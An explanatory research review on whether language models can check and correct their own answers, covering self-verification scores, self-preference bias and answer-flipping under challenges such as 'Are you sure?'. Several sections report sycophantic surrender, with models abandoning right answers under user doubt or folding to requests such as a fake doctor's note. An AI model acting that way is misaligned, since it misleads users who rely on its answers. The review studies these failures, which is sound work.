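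Lee and colleagues found a modest advantage for some reasoning models on their 1,000 hard problems. Most models lost between 0 and 2.5 points when told to refine their answers over several turns. Closed reasoning models, which developers offer only as a service, gained between 0 and 2.6 points. But most DeepSeek models declined, and DeepSeek's reasoning models did worse than other reasoning models. High baselines can't explain these losses, because even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 31.3%.

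The models could often fix those errors when told what was missing from their answers. With this feedback from Lee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3% by the third turn, and o3-mini reached 98.2% by the fifth. When working alone, the models mainly lacked knowledge of what to change.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* also found that additional self-correction methods take reasoning models a long time and help them little. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which other researchers usually class as a general assistant, and its comparison includes methods that use external tools. The finding fits the idea that a model gains less from checking its work if it has already done so, but it doesn't explain why some such models lose accuracy.

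The experimental set-up can complicate this comparison, as it does in Zhang's results. Microsoft's reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers on GSM8K to 1,216, fixing 27 wrong answers and spoiling 31 right ones. But about half of its first attempts hit a length limit before it had finished reasoning, so the revision step often let it complete an interrupted attempt. The near-zero change is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with unlimited reasoning.

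### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which could explain why they might gain less. Shallow errors are arithmetic slips, which a model can fix by redoing the calculation. Deep errors are misreadings of the problem or flawed reasoning, which a model is likely to repeat when it checks its work.

Li's three models appear to fit this description. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The other 77% of DeepSeek's errors came from misinterpreting the problem or reasoning badly about it. However, these shares come from the models' own classifications and may be based on a tiny sample. DeepSeek made 30 errors, but 30 errors can't be split to give the reported shares of 44%, 33% and 22%. Nine errors split into four, three and two would give those shares.

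The repeated attempts support the hypothesis better than the single-round test does. After up to three rounds of checking and solving again, GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors, Claude 3 Haiku 61% and DeepSeek 20%. DeepSeek's plausible range is 8% to 39%, well below the other two. Li counted the best result across the rounds, so these figures may overstate how many corrections a user would end up with. Still, the gap is much wider than in the single-round test, where the ranges overlapped.

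Research on code offers some independent support. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) tested four models and found that they often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly but had difficulty with logic errors. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 kept improving over repeated attempts after the others had levelled off. But the models in this study received feedback from running their programs. A crash usually produces a message about where it happened, while a program with faulty logic may only print the wrong number. The logic errors may therefore have been harder to fix because the feedback was less informative.

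Even if strong models do make deeper errors, that would explain small gains but not losses, because failing to fix an error leaves the score unchanged. Accuracy falls only if a model spoils more right answers than it fixes wrong ones, and Li never asked the models to reconsider their right answers. In a single round, DeepSeek fixed 5 errors, so it would lose accuracy if it spoiled more than 5 of its 470 right answers. GPT-3.5 fixed 45, so it could spoil up to 45 of its 332 right answers without losing accuracy.

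A strong model's last few errors are sometimes easy to fix. Gemini Pro got 97% of the satisfiability problems right on its first attempt, and the self-check fixed all seven of its errors. On these problems, the model can find its mistakes by following a mechanical procedure.

### Does the task matter more than the model?

Stav and colleagues think that whether self-checking helps depends mainly on the task. Their best example is the satisfiability problems, where a model can check its answer one condition at a time. On these problems, self-checking fixed 212 wrong answers and spoiled seven right ones in total across all five models. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, by contrast, it changed between 2.9% (Gemini Pro) and 13.3% (Haiku) of all answers from right to wrong.

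Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated the 23 kinds of question in BBEH for how easy their answers are to check. Self-checking tended to help more on the kinds rated easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the ratings and the average gain, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match perfectly. Ratings of how much reasoning a question needs had a correlation of 0.54 with the gain. Self-checking raised scores by an average of 16.2 points on logic puzzles that require piecing together many clues, but lowered them by an average of 4.3 points on film recommendations, which need little reasoning and have no clear test of correctness.

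Baseline accuracy had a correlation of only 0.05 with the gain. This doesn't contradict the break-even formula, which describes what happens when the correction and corruption rates stay the same. These rates evidently varied a great deal from one kind of question to another.

Ease of checking had a correlation of 0.68 with Haiku's gains, but only 0.26 with Mistral's and 0.13 with Gemini 3 Pro's. Stav and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over models tends to strengthen such correlations. So the kind of question predicts the average result well but a particular model's result poorly.

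Earlier work had found that self-critique could help a model on one task and hurt it on another. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, had GPT-3.5 write four answers to each question, criticise each one, and then write a final answer. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, its score for similarity to good answers rose from 66.8 to 72.8. On HotpotQA, where answers require combining several facts, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2%. The criticism caused the fall, because GPT-3.5 scored 80.8% when it saw its four answers without criticism. Llama 2 and Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, gave similar results.

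Li and colleagues then mixed wrong answers into the drafts to see when criticism stopped helping. Criticism began to do harm once about 20% of the drafts were right on easy questions, about 30% on medium questions and about 50% on hard ones. This shows that a single model's break-even point can vary with the difficulty of the question.

The answer format may also matter. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models change their answers more often when writing freely than when choosing from options. The free-text changes often helped in early rounds but became increasingly harmful later. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), five models from Amazon and Anthropic kept all their right answers to a set of maths problems through the later rounds of reflection. On a task where no model changes a right answer to a wrong one, self-checking can't lower any model's accuracy, even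 if some models correct far more of their mistakes than others.

Zhang's larger sample is a better test of whether the task decides the outcome, and it suggests that both the task and the model matter. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from statistical facts. But on every task some models gained and others lost, sometimes by a lot. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.8% to 72.3% on BoolQ.

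On BoolQ, Olmo 3.1 32B gained 1.7 points. It fixed 20.7% of its errors and changed 1.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Llama 3.1 70B fixed 35.0% of its errors but lost 1.1 points because it also changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Even from its higher baseline, Llama would have gained about a point with Olmo's rates.

Zhang did not use the same procedure for every model, so these differences may partly reflect the set-up. Olmo 3 7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision because its checking step kept every answer that the program could read. In other cases, the model wrote a new answer directly. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) found in *The Calibration Floor* that changing the prompt format could reverse the apparent effect for the same model on the same task.

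The strongest claim that recovery depends mainly on the task comes from *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a 2026 conference paper on program repair. It followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they repeatedly revised programs that had failed their tests, and concluded that recovery is "overwhelmingly a task-level property". A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one other first attempt at the same task had passed. Programs that recovered made most of their progress early. In 38% to 49% of the cases that never recovered, the model repeated the same wrong program for ten attempts.

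This result is good evidence that self-repair works mainly on problems already within a model's reach. It is weaker evidence that the choice of model doesn't matter, because a more capable model may solve a task on another attempt when a less capable one can't. The result also covers only the repair of failures, whereas the losses in the experiments above came from changing answers that were already right.

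Programming systems usually avoid that danger because they stop revising once the program passes its tests. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models from three families the error messages from their failed programs, and all seven improved. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) found that the design of the repair process had more effect than the choice of model. Both results involve external feedback, so they don't show that a prompted self-check would help all the same models, but they fit the view that reversals come largely from spoiled answers.

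Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, forced models to keep revising their programs. The share of programs that worked fell from 82.0% after one revision to 67.3% after two, while the share that had worked at some point rose to 84.7%. The models were still finding new solutions, but they were breaking working programs faster than they found them.

Models can also differ widely when the task and the feedback are the same. In *CCTU* (2026), a program checked whether models had followed complex rules while using software tools, and gave them detailed feedback when they hadn't. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its errors and OpenAI's o3 corrected 18.6%. Turning on extended reasoning helped some models correct themselves and made others worse at it. The gap between Claude and o3 may partly reflect how hard their errors were to fix, because each model was correcting its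 own. A better test would give every model the same set of right and wrong answers to revise.

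## Are models' verdicts on their own answers reliable across families?

Models' verdicts on their own answers are not reliable across families. Some models' verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones well, while others' verdicts carry almost no information about correctness. On one whole set of questions, a small model approved its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Models that solve problems well also tend to judge other models' answers well, but they often approve their own mistakes.

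A self-verdict tests only whether a model can spot its errors, not whether it can fix them.

### Turning a verdict into a score

When a model is asked whether its answer is "True" or "False", it gives every possible next token a probability before it replies. An experimenter can divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False", and the result serves as the model's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. If "True" gets 0.6 and "False" gets 0.2, the estimate is 0.75.

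The usual measure of such scores is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model's three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and its two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and anything lower means wrong answers tend to score higher.

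AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gave every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98 would have a perfect AUROC, even though it would say "True" every time. To use its verdicts, someone would have to find the right cut-off for that model.

With a strong model, AUROC can also depend on very few errors. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini got 96.3% of 108 medical questions right, so its AUROC of 0.786 depended on only four wrong answers. According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), a gap between two models on measures of this kind may reflect their skill at the task rather than how well they judge their own answers. A model that guesses most of its answers has little basis for telling which guesses are right.

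### Five small models and two sets of questions

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared self-verdicts with a confidence score that needs no second prompt. Phalod measured the probability each model assigned to each option, averaged over the option's tokens, and took the most probable option as the model's answer instead of having the model write one. The confidence score is the probability of that option relative to the others. The table below shows the AUROC of both scores on ARC-Challenge, which contains hard school science questions, and on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

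| Model | ARC: baseline accuracy | ARC: answer probability | ARC: self-verdict | TruthfulQA: baseline accuracy | TruthfulQA: answer probability | TruthfulQA: self-verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2% | 0.555 | 0.886 | 52.9% | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.2% | 0.557 | 0.765 | 43.9% | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 53.4% | 0.547 | 0.759 | 46.8% | 0.590 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 27.8% | 0.511 | 0.463 | 40.1% | 0.614 | 0.494 |
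| TinyLlama 1.1B | 27.9% | 0.484 | 0.525 | 26.5% | 0.562 | 0.363 |

The self-verdict worked very well for Qwen 7B on the science questions. Among the half of its answers with the highest verdict scores, 12.1% were wrong, compared with 36.2% among the half with the highest answer probability.

On TruthfulQA, the self-verdict was better than answer probability for Qwen 7B and worse for TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model, and all three differences are too large to be due to chance. (The DeepSeek model's smaller drop on ARC could be noise.) The DeepSeek model's verdicts on TruthfulQA were uninformative (AUROC 0.494), while TinyLlama's were misleading (0.363). Of the half of its answers that TinyLlama rated highest, 81.6% were wrong, compared with 73.5% of all its answers. A small model may rate the misconceptions in TruthfulQA above the truth. Phalod suggests that a fluent false answer may be harder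 for a model to detect than shaky reasoning, but didn't test this.

The free score was also a weak baseline, barely better than guessing on ARC. Phalod tried a second free score, which adds up the log-probabilities of an option's tokens instead of averaging them. For Qwen 7B, its AUROC was still below the self-verdict's on ARC (0.753) but well above it on TruthfulQA (0.742). The comparison is imperfect because the summed score sometimes selects a different answer, but it suggests that much of the self-verdict's advantage came from the weakness of the first free score.

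### When the verdict is a single token

The DeepSeek model's poor result may be due more to the test than to the model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the long reasoning of its larger model R1. Phalod read the verdict from the first token after the prompt, so the model couldn't reason first. Phalod also scored its answers without any reasoning, and it got only 27.8% of the science questions right, when guessing among four options would give 25%. Qwen 7B, which is about the same size, scored more than twice as high. Phalod doesn't claim to know which difference between the two models matters.

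Larger tests also found that question format can change which models look good. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) had 33 recent models answer MMLU exam questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The models gave their confidence together with the answer, so this isn't strictly a self-check. The full DeepSeek-R1 did well, with an AUROC of 0.769. But in a separate test, which Cacioli analyses in *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), models chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it, and R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers.

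Three of Google's Gemma 3 models had the opposite pattern. Their choices to keep or withdraw an answer were somewhat related to whether it was right, but their stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.498 and 0.565, where 0.5 is chance level. Across the 20 models that took both tests, results on one did not predict results on the other (rank correlation 0.00). The tests used different questions as well as different formats, so format may not be the only reason for the mismatch.

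A model's family doesn't predict much about how reliably it judges its own answers either. In the MMLU test, the average AUROC for each family ranged from 0.573 for Gemma to 0.777 for Anthropic. OpenAI's five models alone ranged from 0.582 to 0.800, a wider spread than the one between family averages.

### Judging their own answers and other models' answers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) let models reason at length before giving a verdict, which avoids the single-token problem. They tested 37 models on nine tasks, including maths, logic puzzles and factual questions. Each model judged its own answers (self-verification), those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families. They counted base models and the assistants trained from them as separate families.

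A model's verdicts can be accurate without being useful. A model that gets 95% of questions right and approves everything it writes gives the correct verdict 95% of the time but catches no errors. Lu and colleagues therefore measured how much accuracy would improve if a model kept answering until the judge accepted an answer. They define this gain as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right.

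Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 60% overall to 81.8% among accepted answers, a gain of 21.8 percentage points. With the same judge, a model that starts at 95% would rise to 98.3%, a gain of only 3.3 points.

This use of a verdict helps whenever the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. A high baseline accuracy can shrink the gain but can't turn it into a loss, so there is no break-even accuracy as there is with critique and revision. The gain can be positive for one model and negative for another only if the second accepts its wrong answers at a higher rate than its right ones, as TinyLlama did on TruthfulQA.

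The formula is somewhat optimistic because it pools all the questions, as if the user could skip any question whose answers the judge rejects. In practice, if a model never gets a question right, repeated attempts can only end when the judge accepts a wrong answer. Still, Lu and colleagues ran the procedure with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per question, and found that the formula predicted the actual gains well.

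Models gained least from verifying their own answers and most from judging answers from other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from another family. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained some benefit from judging their own answers, while Qwen3 models and the DeepSeek models (smaller Qwen models trained on R1's outputs) gained almost none.

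Lu and colleagues suspect that the last two groups gain little because these models have already checked their work. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's first answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. However, such phrases can be a verbal habit rather than a sign of a real check. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that most such checks have little effect on the final answer.

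In both Qwen generations, post-training (everything after pretraining) raised average accuracy, by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3, but reduced the gain from self-verification. The post-trained models rejected fewer of their own right answers than the base models did, but accepted more of their own wrong ones. Their gain from judging other families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

This contrast arises partly because a more accurate model has fewer of its own errors to catch. The other families it judges still include much weaker models, such as a Llama with one billion parameters, which make many more errors. That doesn't explain why the trained models accepted a larger share of their own errors, but those errors may have become harder to spot.

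### Do models favour their own errors?

Strong models' errors are hard for any judge to catch. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. A strong model could therefore accept most of its own errors without being biased towards its own answers.

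Separating the two explanations requires having every model judge the same errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with six models that can read images. They collected the models' wrong answers to questions about medical images and had each model judge every answer, without saying which model had written it. Their analysis accounted for some judges being lenient toward every model's answers and some errors being hard for every judge to spot.

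All six models still favoured their own errors, so the bias appeared in every family tested, but its strength varied a lot. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher if it had written the answer itself. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

The likely cause is that the model makes the same mistake twice. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. Zhou and colleagues' case studies fit this explanation, since judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they were judging. A judge using this method catches other models' errors but accepts any error it would also make.

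These wrong verdicts also blocked correction. When Jin and colleagues fed the verdicts back to the models over five rounds, at least two-thirds of the initially wrong answers in every dataset ended up wrong and approved, and at most 5.9% ended up right. Medical images are an especially hard case, though. The models accepted wrong answers to medical questions 22 to 34 points more often than wrong answers to general ones.

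Self-preference may also depend on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little sign of it when four models revised text to meet requirements that a program could check.

### Picking the best of several answers

Comparing its answers might be easier for a model than judging each one alone. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had 14 models write four answers to each question and then choose the best. They compared the chosen answers with a random pick from the same four, so any improvement had to come from the model's judgement.

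Most models did about as well as the random pick. The only two statistically significant improvements were on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where Llama 2 70B rose from 53.2% to 56.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 67.1% to 69.2%. On the same questions, Llama 2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2%, a drop too large to be noise with nearly 18,000 questions. The effect therefore reversed within one family, between two base models that differ mainly in size.

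However, part of the small model's loss may come from the scoring. When a model's choice was unreadable, Jiang and colleagues scored it as if the model had picked its worst answer. They report that unreadable choices were rare on average, often below 5%, but a small base model could easily produce more of them than the other models.

Preference training and instruction tuning didn't reliably help. On the GSM8K maths problems, the base version of Llama 2 70B rose from 44.0% to 46.2%, while the chat version fell from 42.5% to 36.6%.

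The models could choose well when the wrong answers were obviously wrong. In a follow-up experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong trivia answers with correct answers to unrelated questions, and the models' choices then beat the random pick by a large margin. So the models understood the task but had trouble with the plausible mistakes they had produced themselves.

### Does skill at solving predict skill at judging?

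Models that are better at solving problems also tend to be better at judging answers when those answers come from a mixture of models. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models and found a strong correlation between the two abilities, above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, better solvers were only slightly better judges.

Much stronger models show the same general link. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues had mathematicians mark 200 olympiad-level proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, step by step. GPT-5 had the largest share of fully correct proofs and Claude the smallest (4 out of 72). The three models ranked in the same order when they judged the whole collection. GPT-5 scored 89.7%, Gemini 85.7% and Claude 78.2% on the average of two rates, the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Weaker judges approved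 nearly everything. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones.

Solving skill is a much poorer guide to how well a model judges itself. In Lu and colleagues' tests, better solvers judged their own answers more accurately but gained no more from doing so. Comparisons between models can't show why, because the models differ in many ways. Chen and colleagues' experiment is more informative because they trained copies of the same Qwen2.5 models on the same maths problems, some to solve them and some to judge their own solutions.

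The copies trained to solve got better at solving, but not correspondingly better at judging their own work. When they judged another model's solutions, this training raised accuracy by 0.4 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4.4 for the 7-billion one, but lowered it by 4.6 for the 3-billion one. Training to judge raised this accuracy for all three, by between 5 and 17 points, and also made them about as good at solving as the copies trained to solve. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports that models of the same three sizes all reached an AUROC of about 0.75 after being trained to recognise what they know, although the 3-billion one had started at only 0.601.

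A model can still look like a better judge of its own answers because it gets more questions right. In Cacioli's test, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5, and the newer model was less confident on questions both versions got wrong. The AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, but mostly because Gemma 4 correctly answered 82.6% of the questions the older model had got confidently wrong. On the questions that only Gemma 4 got wrong, its stated confidence still averaged 90.8 out of 100.

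## What happens when a model is simply asked whether it is sure?

The result depends on the model and on the exact words of the challenge. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions, then replied to their answers with "Are you sure?" In separate conversations, they replied to the same first answers with "You are wrong!" After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 went from 133 right answers to 67, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 to 132.

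| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": fixed | Spoiled | Right afterwards | "You are wrong!": fixed | Spoiled | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 | 72 | 67 | 11 | 30 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 | 9 | 132 | 11 | 93 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 | 2 | 174 | 11 | 14 | 166 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 | 6 | 79 | 18 | 14 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 lost 66 correct answers overall, while the other three models gained between one and six. Those gains could easily be chance, so they don't show that the question helps some models. Chance can't explain the gap between GPT-5.2, which changed 54% of its right answers to wrong ones, and Claude, which changed 7% from nearly the same baseline accuracy.

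Claude was the steadier model in the first test, but when the user said "You are wrong!", it changed 71% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 23% for GPT-5.2. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that doubt and flat contradiction trigger different learned habits. They don't report how much the models could reason before replying, which can change the result.

### Why doubt can lead to repair or surrender

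Asking a model "Are you sure?" gives it another chance to work through the problem, but it also applies social pressure, because people rarely ask this about an answer they agree with. If users mostly challenge wrong answers, a challenge is some evidence of an error, and a model can reasonably treat it that way. In these experiments, a challenge is not evidence of an error, because the experimenters challenge every answer, right or wrong.

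*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of a user's doubt from the effect of being asked again by changing only the user's second message. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. When the user then said "Again, briefly," the model changed 12 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 4 wrong ones. When the user instead said "I think that's wrong," it changed 71 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12. Most of the new errors therefore came from the user's doubt rather than from answering twice.

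It is also difficult for a self-check to help with trivia, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't work it out. The model left 81 wrong answers uncorrected when asked once to answer again. Further requests fixed only two of them by the fifth turn, and starting a new conversation fixed none. But when the user stated the right answer, without calling the first one wrong, the model corrected 57 of the 81.

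Earlier models tended to give in when asked whether they were sure. In the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models' answers on seven tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers, and all ten became less accurate, by 17% on average. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. The researchers capped every reply at 200 tokens, so the models had little room to rework a problem.

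### Letting the model finish its reply

Lee tested how much such a cap matters, using OLMo-2-7B and three sizes of Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The models had to answer immediately at first, and Lee took the option letter with the highest next-token probability as the answer. After the challenge, the model wrote a free reply of up to 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens. Lee then added the words "Final answer: (" and read the option probabilities again. This avoided a scoring error from Lee's pilot tests, in which a program searching the reply picked up options that the model had only mentioned.

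| Model and questions | Token limit | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.6) |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 (+2.9 to +8.5) |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 (−5.1 to −0.3) |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 (+0.9 to +6.8) |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 21.3% | 3.6% | −0.1 (−1.7 to +1.3) |
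| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 (+2.1 to +5.9) |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 (−4.8 to +2.4) |

On MMLU, Qwen3-4B lost 1.3 points when its replies were kept short, though that loss may be noise, and gained 5.7 when it had room to finish. Qwen3-8B is the clearest case, because its loss with short replies and its gain with long ones are both statistically significant.

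The longer limit didn't make the models more likely to stick to their answers. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B changed more of its right answers to wrong ones with long replies than with short ones, but its correction rate more than tripled. Presumably a model can abandon an answer in one sentence but needs several to rework a problem, so a short limit mostly prevents corrections.

Some of this gain may have little to do with the challenge. The models gave their first answers without any reasoning, so the long reply was their first chance to think about the question. An instruction to reason before answering might have helped them as much, but Lee didn't test this. Kamoi and colleagues found the same weakness in earlier experiments. A model that already reasons before it answers may gain much less from a challenge.

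Among the cases with long replies, only OLMo on ARC shows an estimated loss, and that loss may be noise. OLMo's baseline accuracy of 76.6% was just above its break-even accuracy of 74.2%. The corruption rates are firmer evidence that the models behave differently, because OLMo changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often as Qwen3-4B did on questions from the same set. With Qwen3-4B's two rates, OLMo would have gained almost nine points.

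The reply limit can also determine which model looks sycophantic. When Lee made OLMo respond to the challenge with only an option letter and no reasoning, it never changed an answer. When allowed 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers on MMLU. Uncertainty doesn't explain all such changes, since Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

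### Firm models and changeable ones

In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) challenged five models' answers to 2,511 maths word problems. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Microsoft's Phi-4 kept at least 97% of their right answers. GPT-4o and Phi-4 also kept more than 70% of their wrong ones. A DeepSeek model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on R1's reasoning, kept only 56.6% of its right answers after "Are you sure?", but corrected at least 62% of its errors. It had started with 95% right, so those rates imply that its accuracy fell by about 38 percentage points.

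That loss is suspicious, because the DeepSeek model's wrong answers became right more often than its right answers stayed right. If it could correct its answers to problems it had failed, it should have been able to confirm its answers to the easier ones. The scoring may explain the loss, since Lachenmaier and colleagues counted a reply as wrong unless it gave the number in a marked format. A model that replied "Yes, I'm sure" without repeating the number would have a right answer counted as wrong. This could also explain why Mistral 7B kept 63.8% of its right answers after "Are you sure?" but 92.2% when the challenge quoted its answer.

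Asking "Are you sure?" helped the same DeepSeek model on 2,600 problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Before the challenge, the model had correctly said that information was missing only 18% of the time, and its rates afterward imply a gain of 35 to 41 points. A habit of backing away from numerical answers could help explain both results, since that is the right response to these problems but a mistake on solvable ones.

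### Arguments that the model wrote itself

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite of a bare challenge by giving models an argument without a user expressing doubt. They had seven models write short arguments for wrong answers to MMLU questions. In a new conversation, each model answered the question normally and, if it was right, read one of its own arguments without being told who wrote it. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its right answers and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3%.

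Nikeghbal and colleagues then added a sentence to tell the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. All seven models abandoned more right answers, by 7.1 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which had almost no right answers left to abandon, to 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B.

This may matter for critique and revision, where a model reads its own criticism of its answer. If the result carries over, a flawed critique becomes more persuasive to a model simply because it is labeled as the model's own. Nikeghbal and colleagues tested only answers that were right at first, so their results don't show whether the same label would also help a model accept valid criticism.

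Lengthening an argument from one sentence to ten raised the share of abandoned answers by 10.5 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B and lowered it by 3.8 for GPT-5.1, although the decrease may be noise. Larger Qwen models were steadier than smaller ones, but size didn't predict much across families. For example, Llama 3.3 70B abandoned right answers almost twice as often as Qwen3.5-9B.

### What depends on the developer

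The largest comparison across developers is *Conduct Under Pressure*, in which Parikh (2026) sent scripted conversations to 60 models from 13 developers. In each conversation, the user pushes for four turns against a position the model should keep. One user insists that 5 × 9 is 54, and another wants a doctor's note for a sick day they didn't take. A model "folds" if it gives up the position at any point.

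Newer and more capable models folded less. The rank correlation between folding and a public index of capability was −0.64 on the first three conversations and −0.69 on six more that Parikh wrote later. Capability and release date rose together so closely that the data can't show which one matters.

Whether a model folded depended much less clearly on its developer. On the first three conversations, the differences between developers could have been due to chance. On the later six, the rates ran from 7% for Anthropic's models to 58% for Meta's, but much of the difference between developers came from one conversation, in which a student wants the model to be happy that they are leaving nursing school to run an online shop. Many models warned the student twice and then apologised for the warnings. Parikh counts that as folding, but accepts that a reasonable person might do the same.

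How models held their position varied more consistently by developer. Anthropic's models more often named the user's feelings, warned of consequences and offered an alternative, while OpenAI's models named feelings and gave warnings less often. Both patterns reappeared in the later conversations.

So a model's manner may indicate who made it but not whether it will keep its answer. In Lee's MMLU test, OLMo opened 80% of its long replies with a concession but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined 32,340 replies from 14 models to scripted disagreement, and Parikh notes that when those models apologized, they usually left their claim unchanged.

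Only two of Parikh's nine conversations concern a fact, and the user is not right in any of them. If a model rarely gives in, the cause could therefore be good judgement or a tendency to keep its answer whether or not the user is right.

### Can a model resist pressure and still accept correction?

Lee tried to reduce surrender by steering, which means changing a model's internal state while it runs. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Lee averaged these lists over cases where the model kept a right answer, then subtracted the average over cases where it abandoned one. Adding the result to the model's state should make it more likely to keep its answer.

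The strongest push cut Qwen3-4B's corruption rate from 6.1% to zero. It also cut the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy didn't change. The effect was weak on Qwen3-8B, and on OLMo it was no different from the effect of pushing in a random direction.

Steering could still help if it were applied only to right answers. With perfect knowledge of which ones were right, it would have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.9 points. When Lee used a predictor of correctness instead, the gain was at most 0.4 points. The predictor separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.81), but not well enough for a larger gain.

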